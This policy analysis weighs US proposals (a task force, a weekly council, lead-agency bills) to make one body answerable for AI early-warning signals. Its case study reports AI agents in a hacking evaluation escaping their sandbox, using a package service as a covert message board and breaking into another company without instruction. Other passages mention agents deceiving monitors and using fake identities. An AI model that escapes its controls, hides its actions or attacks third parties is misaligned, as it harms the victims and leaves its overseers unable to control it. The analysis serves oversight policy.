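# Proposals to assign a clear owner to AI early-warning signals

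## What it means to own an AI warning

Proposals to give AI warnings an owner would make one named body answerable for evidence that an AI system is becoming dangerous. Most come from the United States, which has no comprehensive federal law on artificial intelligence. Several agencies there could take up such evidence, but no general rule requires any of them to act on it. The reasoning behind the proposals comes from two earlier failures. Before the financial crisis of 2008, and again in the first weeks of COVID-19, people warned officials who had no duty to act. The current designs are a White House task force, such as the one of October 2026, a lead agency with a duty to respond, a stability council of regulators, a permanent preparedness office, state and European laws that name who receives reports, a single national recipient for mandatory reports, and public registers of warnings.

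### Recipients and owners

A warning signal is evidence, available before serious harm has occurred, that an AI system has, or may soon have, a dangerous capability or behaviour. It could be a test result, an entry in a security log or an engineer's memo. A recipient is a body to which people send such warnings. An owner is a recipient with a duty to receive the warning, decide what to do about it and answer for the decision.

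Two legal devices can make the recipient of a warning more like its owner. A trigger is a condition fixed in advance that sets off a required action. For example, a rule might require any test to stop the same day if the model under test reaches the internet without permission. A duty to respond is a legal obligation to act on a warning, or to give reasons for not acting, within a set time. Because a trigger fixes the decision in advance, it helps when the people on duty are tired or under pressure to carry on, but it covers only situations its drafters foresaw. A duty to respond also covers unforeseen situations, but an official can satisfy it by giving a poor reason for not acting.

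California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives a state office the job of receiving AI warnings but does not require it to act on the danger. Since January 2026, the law has required large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. A developer might report, for example, that a model in ordinary use has been deceiving the people who monitor it. Under the text that the California Legislature passed, the office must send a report on such incidents to the Legislature and the Governor, but it does not have to decide whether the model should keep running or explain why it took no further action. The office could therefore fulfill its duties even if the model did serious damage a month later.

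Arnold and Llerena (2026) similarly argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if reports stay within a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting but gets little of the benefit.

### Two warnings without an owner

In 2001 James Rokakis, the treasurer of Cuyahoga County in Ohio, warned a governor of the Federal Reserve that easy mortgage money was feeding a wave of house-flipping around Cleveland. He expected new rules to follow. "I thought it would result in action being taken," he later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official panel on the crash, in a passage of its report quoted by Fortune (2011). "It was kind of quaint." The Fed had the authority to act. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) listed the central bank's failure to stop the flow of toxic mortgages among the causes of the crisis. It also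 found that the government had ample power to avert the crash and chose not to use it, Insurance Journal (2011) reported. But no rule required a Fed governor to answer a county treasurer or to explain a decision not to act. Only the six Democrats among the commission's ten members endorsed the report, which weakens its verdict on blame but not Rokakis's account of his own warning.

The warning of early 2020 was much louder. On 30 January the World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 a public health emergency of international concern, its highest level of alarm under the International Health Regulations. The regulations bind states to notify WHO of possible emergencies, but the recommendations that accompany a declaration are only advice. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021), which reviewed the international response, found that too many countries took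 a "wait and see" approach for the next month. It called February 2020 "a lost month", in a passage quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. Many governments acted only after WHO first used the word pandemic on 11 March, nearly six weeks after the declaration. The panel also faulted the timing of the declaration itself. According to Gulf News, it thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, eight days before WHO declared the emergency.

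### The Hugging Face incident

AI had its own case in July 2026, and most of what the public knows about it comes from the two companies involved. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed it first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intruder that used a malicious dataset to run code on a processing server, harvested credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. An autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole campaign, and the log held more than 17,000 events. The company did not know which model powered the agent system. It had stopped the intrusion, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the matter to law enforcement.

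Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had left off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products. It relied on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers whose only outward link was Artifactory, a service that fetched software packages. The agents found an unknown flaw in Artifactory, reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said that between 11 and 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody had instructed them to attack another company. This kind of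 event is called a control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach limits set by its operator.

The break-in was not the first sign of trouble. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observed an agent using Artifactory as a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The tests went on |
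| 27 June | An alert about network scanning; responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Evidence that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public notice | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data |
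| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of Artifactory credentials | Investigated and began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Told Hugging Face that the two cases were probably one |

OpenAI therefore recognised its own agents more than three weeks after the alert of 27 June, nine days after their first command on a Hugging Face server, and four days after Hugging Face's notice.

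The June alert is the most instructive entry in the table. Responders that day found the message board and connected it to the evaluation. But OpenAI says that when it rebuilt Artifactory about a week later, the board's existence and significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". By then, two groups of employees had seen the signal, but it had not reached the people who could have kept the tests shut down. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the technical report as an admission that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

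In OpenAI's defence, its responders closed the route the agents had used and revoked credentials on 5 July, and told Artifactory's maker about the flaw the next day. The agents then found a different flaw. The alert of 19 July came from OpenAI's own monitoring. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), that OpenAI identified its agents only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and gone to the FBI. That order is correct, but OpenAI's staff found the misbehaviour inside their own network without help, and needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect it with the break-in.

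It is harder to check what OpenAI knew before July. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour with the company's permission. Mission Local reported, however, that OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July and that they agreed not to examine how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The accounts of the late-May sighting and the 27 June decision therefore come mainly from OpenAI itself. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, September 2026) dates the agents' first probing of Hugging Face to May, nearly two months before the hack. OpenAI's technical report also records agents using exposed Hugging Face accounts that month, but the company says it has no evidence of a link to the July breach.

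OpenAI's remedy resembles a small ownership scheme. Severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and if the paged teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company also promises to settle which teams must join a response and who may halt a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. It says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had improved its monitors with hindsight, on the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, so that estimate deserves some caution. The larger limit is that OpenAI set these rules for itself and can change them.

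### Who in government had to be told

Arguably, nobody owns an AI warning. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the threat is imminent, according to a California State Assembly analysis. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

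Arnold and Llerena explain why that reading is plausible. The statute lists four kinds of incident, and three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The risk condition is the hardest to meet after an intrusion that injured no one. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes further and treats the evaluation as exempt. Arnold and Llerena think this is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not an attack on a real company. They also note that New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents in the same words, so those states' laws would have added nothing.

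The EU's AI Act also requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that this duty applies only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible for the intrusion. That does not exclude the whole incident, though, since GPT-5.6 was on sale and GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part.

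Officials heard about the incident, in many cases through the news. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, was briefed on OpenAI's disclosure and was monitoring the situation, according to a report carried by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats published a bipartisan request for a briefing that cited public reporting, and the fifteen attorneys general also relied on public reporting. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Rep. Greg Casar had asked which ones, and complained in a letter of 2 September that OpenAI's written reply named none (Casar 2026). So the White House had the warning within days, but no statute specified what anyone there had to decide about it. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants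 California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Five questions for every design

A design that would have changed this outcome needs a good answer to each of these:

1. Who must receive the warning?
2. Who must decide, and by when?
3. What can that body order?
4. What follows if it does nothing?
5. Would the arrangement survive a change of president or a budget cut?

Whether and when a warning is received depends on which incidents must be reported and who notices them. If the law covers only harm to outsiders, OpenAI's reporting period would have started on 20 July, when it understood what its agents had done. If the law covers any unauthorised escape onto the internet, the period would have started in late May. A rule that binds only developers would not have required a report from Hugging Face, which saw the attack first.

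Deadlines matter because the agents were fast. They went from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. No government office was going to step in that quickly, so the useful time to act was earlier. But a 15-day limit starting from the 27 June alert would have expired on 12 July, in the middle of the break-in.

A body can have the power to give orders or the duty to decide without having the other. The Fed had the power to write mortgage rules but no duty to answer Rokakis. Casar asked OpenAI for its logs and did not get them. The attorneys general sent the company a letter telling it to cease its advanced hacking evaluations, but they would have needed a court order to enforce it. An owner of AI warnings would need at least the authority to obtain records, and probably also to halt a test or alert a third party in danger.

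Without consequences for inaction, a duty to respond to a warning becomes optional in practice. The consequences can be mild. Under an act-or-explain rule, the recipient of a warning must follow its recommendation or justify not doing so. Stronger rules might allow a court to compel a response, or might automatically send an unanswered warning to a higher official. However, an official who is held accountable for ignoring warnings but never for false alarms has a strong incentive to overreact.

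Durability depends partly on legal form. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order without Congress, but only Congress can repeal a statute. Even a body created by statute needs money and staff to act. Durability also depends on how much time passes between a warning and the events that confirm it. OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sightings in May and the break-in, whereas Rokakis gave his warning seven years before the crash.

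## A White House task force with a named official

The quickest way to give AI warnings an owner is for a president to appoint one, which takes a day and needs no vote in Congress. President Trump did something close to this on 4 October 2026, when he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under four officials. In August, Jen Easterly, who ran the federal cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, had proposed a stricter version, in which a council would meet weekly and report to a single accountable person in the White House. Presidents had set up comparable groups for financial markets in 1988 and for COVID-19 in 2020, and both groups had to deal with early warnings.

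### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force deals with AI of every kind, despite its name. An executive order Trump signed on 29 September tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The force has no statutory authority, budget or place in government, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries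 and the former AI czar David Sacks are also members.

Trump's announcement, quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), said the force would coordinate the government's effort to keep America ahead in AI. The force would also protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. The quoted sentence does not cover warnings, and The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported the next day that Trump had not said what powers the force would have.

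The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI. By the end of that window, on 12 February 2027, the force must complete a report on the risks and opportunities of AI that also determines what the federal government is responsible for. The force has also asked the president's science and technology advisers to study AI risk in three areas, including "model control and accountability". Its first four months will therefore be largely spent on study, including of who in government should handle AI.

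Michael has the assignment closest to ownership of early-warning signals. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that he is to build a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and other problems. This would at least give the warnings a recipient. The four leaders also told companies that "delayed notification" and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But by the White House's account, the October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so the leaders had no new penalty for late reporting or inadequate correction.

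*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two cases of delayed notification. OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It waited a month to tell the Australian government, then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A named official with a published address would easily solve the inbox problem. The delay is harder to fix because, as of 30 November, when Fischer and Presta wrote, no US federal law clearly required a company to report such a breakout.

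By early December the public knew the task force mainly through announcements of its members, charter, division of work and commissioned study. People could also be confused about whom to call, because in November the Justice Department launched a separate "Super Intelligence Task Force" meant to stop bad actors from manipulating the technology, according to Bonk (2026), in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*.

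### The White House accord

The task force relies on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, a few days before Trump announced the force. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. They concern internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The one-page document has no penalties or timeline, though Trump has called it "morally binding". Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the signing but did not sign.

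Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run the working group that is supposed to put the accord into practice. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton knows this model well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020. The SEC supervises FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate one another. FINRA can fine or expel a broker because securities law obliges most brokers to join it. An AI counterpart based on the accord would bind only companies that chose to join, and they could presumably leave if they disliked a decision.

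### Easterly's weekly council

Easterly's full proposal is available in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a reprint dated 25 August. It has no byline, but the writer says they led CISA from 2021 to 2025, which identifies Easterly. The essay begins with the Hugging Face intrusion and an Anthropic agent that used fake identities to try to get malicious code into open-source software. Neither did consequential harm, which Easterly argues will make them easy for officials to dismiss. She compares this to the summer of 2001, when American agencies held several pieces of evidence about the September 11 plot but nobody put them together in time.

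The council would meet every week. Technical leaders from the frontier developers and the government's top intelligence and security officials would review incidents, near-misses and newly discovered capabilities. They would also cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and intelligence on Chinese and other foreign developers. The members would look for the worst plausible explanation that fits all of this evidence and work out what the government should do immediately if it were correct. Each meeting would end with a classified assessment that sets out the most likely scenarios, the evidence for and against them, the gaps in knowledge and concrete steps to reduce the risk.

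That assessment would go to one senior White House official, accountable for deciding what happens next. Easterly wants this person to have the authority to order additional government testing, convene an emergency response and take the gravest risks to the president. This improves on a discussion group because one person has to make a decision every week and everyone on the council knows who it is. But none of the three powers applies to companies, so the official could not stop a developer's test, demand its logs or make it warn a third party. Even the power to order testing is limited, since the government can test an unreleased model only if it has access to it. Easterly wrote in a June essay, *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I* (2026), that the review order Trump planned and then scrapped would have "asked" companies to send in new models. The order he signed soon afterwards was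 similar, with a shorter review.

Easterly says the council would need no new agency or statute, and cites her experience at CISA, where she built the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. Through it, technology companies, including AI labs, shared sensitive threat information with the government and their competitors. She calls the collaborative imperfect and hard, but argues it proved that fierce rivals will cooperate on security when the government convenes them with a purpose. She says it lacked "cadence and consequence", which the weekly meeting and the accountable official are meant to supply.

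The precedent supports part of this claim. A president can convene a meeting and give a member of the White House staff a job without asking Congress. But the collaborative had a statute behind it. The defence act for fiscal year 2021 directed the Department of Homeland Security to create a joint cyber planning office, and CISA launched the collaborative the following August. A 2015 law also protected companies that shared cyber threat data, including by barring regulators from using the data against the company that supplied it. An AI company describing its own model's misbehaviour would want similar protection, and a White House official could not promise it with the force of a statute.

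Another limit is that the council could discuss only what its members knew. OpenAI's incident leaders did not learn how significant the agents' message board was when staff first found it, so an OpenAI executive at a June meeting might have had nothing to report.

### The President's Working Group on Financial Markets

President Reagan created the Working Group by executive order in March 1988, five months after American share prices fell by more than a fifth in a single day. Its members were the Treasury secretary, who chaired it, and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. Reagan asked them to consider the lessons of the crash and report to him within 60 days. The group had no power to issue orders, but each member kept the legal powers of their own agency. The Treasury provided the staff.

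This worked rather well at first. In May 1988 the group recommended that stock and futures markets halt trading together, for one hour if the Dow Jones index dropped 250 points in a day and for two hours if it dropped 400. The exchanges adopted the halts that October and first used them in 1997. The group's four officials had no collective powers, but they could bring this about because two of them already regulated the exchanges under statute. The Super Intelligence Force has no member with comparable authority over AI developers.

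Ten years later the group faced an early warning from one of its own members. Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, was worried about over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts that banks trade outside exchanges and whose value depends on some other asset. On 7 May 1998 the CFTC published a paper in which it asked whether these contracts needed more oversight. The three other members of the Working Group issued a joint statement the same day expressing "grave concerns" about the paper. They feared that even raising the question would cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts worth trillions of dollars. They asked Congress to restrain the CFTC, and in October Congress blocked new rules for about six months. Only weeks earlier, the Federal Reserve had organised a private rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions.

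In November 1999, after Born had left, the Working Group recommended exempting most of these contracts from the law the CFTC enforced, and Congress largely did so in December 2000. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later called that legislation a "key turning point" on the way to the 2008 crash.

Born's warning had everything that Easterly's design is supposed to provide. It came from an expert and reached the most senior people in the field, who responded quickly. They also gave reasons, so an act-or-explain rule might not have changed the outcome. But they disagreed with her and had better access to Congress than she did. The position that helps a White House group assemble signals also makes it easy for the group to settle on a view and shut out a dissenter.

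The group did little better as the crisis approached. In February 2007 it published principles for hedge funds and other private pools of capital that relied mainly on market discipline. It released its diagnosis of the mortgage crisis on 13 March 2008, correctly blaming the collapse of lending standards for subprime mortgages. That evening the investment bank Bear Stearns told regulators that it was running out of cash. Congress responded to the wider crash in 2010 by creating FSOC, a council with its own powers.

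### The White House Coronavirus Task Force

The White House announced its Coronavirus Task Force on 29 January 2020, with Alex Azar, the health secretary, in charge. Like the Working Group, it could make recommendations but not give orders. Azar and the president held the federal legal powers, and state and local officials held most of the power to close schools and businesses.

The task force's first two days are the best evidence for the design. On 31 January, Azar declared a public health emergency, and Trump barred entry to most foreign nationals who had recently been in China. A group of agencies without a presidential mandate would probably not have moved as fast.

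Then progress slowed. On the day of the announcement, Peter Navarro, the president's trade adviser, had written a memo warning that the virus could kill as many as half a million Americans. He sent a second, graver memo on 23 February. By then the government's senior health officials had concluded that containment was failing and that the president should prepare the country for measures such as closing schools, according to a New York Times investigation published that April. They planned to brief Trump, but before they could, Nancy Messonnier of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told reporters on 25 February that the virus would spread in the United States and might severely disrupt daily life. Share prices fell, Trump was furious, and the briefing did not take place. The next day he put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the task force, four weeks after giving the job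 to Azar.

The White House issued its first national guidelines on social distancing on 16 March, 19 days after the change. Other countries with very different arrangements also wasted February, so one cannot blame the task force for the whole delay. But the episode complicates the claim that access to the president speeds up decisions. Access did speed up a travel ban, which Trump was willing to order. When the warning was politically damaging, the same access meant that his displeasure could stop it and could lead to the named official's removal.

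### Speed, leverage and candour

Speed is still a serious argument for a task force. Trump's went from announcement to charter in 11 days, whereas Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. Because AI agents can take over a company's servers in half a day, having an imperfect recipient for warnings this winter may be more useful than waiting until 2029 for a good one. An official close to the president can also bring together agencies that would otherwise keep information to themselves. Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, can compare what American companies report with what foreign developers are doing.

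The task force has some leverage even without a statute. Michael has vowed to use a range of executive tools, including export controls, against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. Companies that want federal contracts or permission to sell abroad therefore have reason to cooperate. However, the Commerce Department administers most export controls, and none of the task force's four leaders comes from that department. Such a threat also works best against a company that is out of favour, and does little to ensure that a friendly company's warning gets the same attention.

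The main objection is that no law obliges any of these officials to act. If a developer sends Michael a warning and he files it away without acting, he has broken no rule. Easterly's official would face more pressure, from a council that meets again in seven days, but would still answer only to the president. The assessments would be classified, so outsiders would struggle to find out whether the official had ignored one. Trump's instruction to keep America ahead makes inaction more likely, because the people who receive a warning must also worry about slowing down the companies that sent it.

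Dependence on one president is a familiar problem in this field. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to require developers of the largest AI models to report their safety test results to the government. This reporting duty was stronger than anything the task force has announced, but Trump revoked the order 15 months later, on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

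Ferguson's position creates a more immediate difficulty, because the FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped their test environments, as Stan reported. A company that sends the task force a frank account of an escape may therefore be giving evidence to the man investigating it. Its lawyers would probably advise it to report as little and as late as possible. The investigation also covers METR, which examined the Hugging Face intrusion, and this may make other outside investigators more cautious.

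The FTC gives the task force its only real enforcement power, since it can compel documents and take companies to court, and a government needs somebody with those powers. But early warnings are mostly ambiguous and embarrassing, and companies hold nearly all of them. A promise of confidentiality is likely to bring in more of that information than a subpoena, which requires the investigator to know what to ask for. Ferguson could step back from the reporting system, or the White House could bar the FTC from using the reports. Either would help a little, although a later administration could reverse it.

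### The five questions applied

| | Super Intelligence Force | Easterly's council |
|---|---|---|
| Who must receive the warning? | Nobody by law; Michael is building a channel | The council, then one senior White House official |
| Who must decide, and by when? | Four leaders with Clayton in the chair; no announced deadline for a warning | The official, after a weekly assessment; no fixed time to respond |
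| What can it order? | Nothing in its own name; its leaders can use their agencies' powers | Government tests and an emergency response, but nothing binding on a company |
| What follows if it does nothing? | Whatever Trump or Wiles chooses | Whatever the president chooses |
| Would it survive a new president? | Only if the successor wants it | Only if the successor wants it |

Easterly's version is better on the first two questions, mostly because it has one official, while the force has four who all have other demanding jobs. A president could improve either design by executive order. The order might name a single official and require that person to answer each serious warning in writing within 48 hours and send a copy to the relevant committees of Congress. This would come close to a legal duty to respond, but not fully create one, because executive orders on how the government runs normally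 include a clause denying anyone the right to enforce them in court.

The last row is less certain than it looks. The Coronavirus Task Force ended with the administration that created it, after less than a year. The Working Group also had only presidential backing, but it was still publishing reports in 2021, under the seventh president it had served. Clayton sat on it as SEC chairman. It was nearly inactive for long periods, though, and it probably lasted partly because it cost little and seldom forced a president to do anything unwelcome.

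## A lead agency with a duty to respond

Congress could pass a law making one agency responsible for AI warnings and requiring it to respond to them, which a president cannot fully do by executive order. Researchers and members of Congress have proposed four candidates: a small evaluation centre in the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Energy Department and a new under secretary of commerce. Two of the proposals include a power to shut models down, but none would require the agency to decide how to respond to a warning. American banking law has included such a requirement since 1991, and its record is the best available evidence on whether one would help with AI.

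### Four candidates

In 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, urged Congress to turn President Biden's reporting rule for AI developers into a statute. CSET (2024) warned that a future president could rescind the executive order behind the rule, as Trump did a year later. It also argued that "early warning helps little if there can be no response to it". Congress could, for example, create a time-limited power to halt the development or deployment of a dangerous system, or require developers to offer a model with advanced hacking skills first to the people who defend critical infrastructure.

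CSET asked for a power to respond, but an agency that has no duty to use such a power may leave it unused, as the Fed did before 2008. The power to evaluate a model is separate from both the power and the duty to respond, since an agency could have it without being able to give the developer orders.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the government's technical centre for AI, funding it properly and designating it the "interagency lead for AI risks". CAISI, which has since become CAISSI, evaluates advanced models within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It would be good at recognising a warning but could not order a developer to do anything. Reporting would stay voluntary at first, although CNAS wanted the White House science office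 to prepare a plan for compulsory reporting and testing in case companies stopped cooperating. A separate working group, led jointly by that office and the National Security Council, would coordinate policy on national security risks. CAISI would probably pass a serious finding to this group, but neither of the bodies leading it would have to act on the finding.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give the lead role to the Department of Homeland Security. Large AI companies would have to maintain the ability to shut their models down and report a "covered incident" to the department within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Covered incidents include a model that sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from a monitor or pursues a goal its developer did not intend,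 as well as unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. Working through CISA, its cybersecurity agency, the department could subpoena records and, once it determined that a covered incident had occurred, order a proportionate response up to a full shutdown. *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that the penalty for defying an order would be up to $20 million a day.

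The order power is strong but narrow in scope. The definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test, and lawyers could argue for months about whether the test ended when the agents escaped. The bill also seems to cover only technology that a company offers to outsiders, which would leave out a research model like the one mainly responsible for the break-in. The draft is dated 13 July 2026, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so its drafters could not have had the case in mind. Lieu has said the bill would not affect open-weight models either, according to a news report carried by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

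Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) chose the Energy Department, whose national laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) contains the strongest evaluation power of the four. Developers of the largest models would have to join a testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. Anyone who released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

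However, a developer that took part could still release a model that failed, because the bill contains no power to halt it. The department would have to give the company a formal report on the risks and send Congress a yearly plan for permanent oversight. The *Review* by Chemical Facility Security News (2025) pointed out that the bill also contains no new funding, but still called it a de facto regulatory scheme because of the penalty for withholding information. Hawley presents the bill as a way to formalise testing that the administration already does informally, according to *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026).

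### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) comes closest to assigning a lead. The bill, sponsored by Republican Rep. Jay Obernolte and Democratic Rep. Lori Trahan, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Developers would report critical safety incidents to this official within 72 hours of learning enough to believe one had occurred. These include "loss of control" of a frontier model even if no one is hurt, so the bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, although it does not define "loss of control." Large developers would also send a summary, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

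The under secretary would have to review each report from a developer. The largest companies would also hire licensed outside assessors, who would have to report at least every six months. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on new findings. This is very close to the time-limited authority CSET suggested.

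The bill would require the under secretary to review the warnings and allow the cabinet secretary to act on them. But the under secretary would have no duty to do anything after the review, and the bill sets no deadline for the cabinet secretary to answer an assessor's referral. An order would also require a catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's alert of 27 June, about agents scanning a network, would almost certainly not have met that threshold.

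Trahan said at a Washington event that the bill would place responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", Roll Call reported. Under the bill, any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency procedure. That would settle who holds the power, but it would leave no other way to impose such a restriction if the Secretary of Commerce did nothing.

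It is unclear whether the new office could do the job. The sponsors' June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have built on CAISI by formally establishing it within the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI would have certified the outside auditors and received their audits. The July bill gives these tasks to the new under secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office" with fewer resources than CAISI would have had.

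| Proposed lead | Power to evaluate | Power to order | Duty to act on a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (CNAS) | Yes, mostly with companies' consent | None | None |
| Homeland Security (kill switch bill) | Subpoenas and investigations, but no testing programme | Up to a shutdown, after a covered incident | None |
| Energy Department (Hawley-Blumenthal) | Compulsory testing | None over a model that tests badly | Report results to the developer and advise Congress |
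| Commerce Department (FRONTIER Act) | Reports, audits and assessments on demand | Suspension, for imminent catastrophic risk | Review developers' reports |

None of the three bills has become law. The FRONTIER Act was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists Lieu's bill as in committee. One of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had wanted a committee vote that month and new language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Committee approval might not have been enough to get the bill to the House floor, since *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached it.

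Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill in mid-September. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act before a recess lasting until after the November election. Senate Republicans blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill* (Mark, 2026) describes a failed attempt by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, to speed up such a bill. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

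### Explaining action but not inaction

The two bills that let officials issue orders require them to justify an order, but not a decision to do nothing after receiving a warning. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce must support a final order with written findings and send Congress a copy within three days. Under the other bill, Homeland Security must report to Congress on each order it issues.

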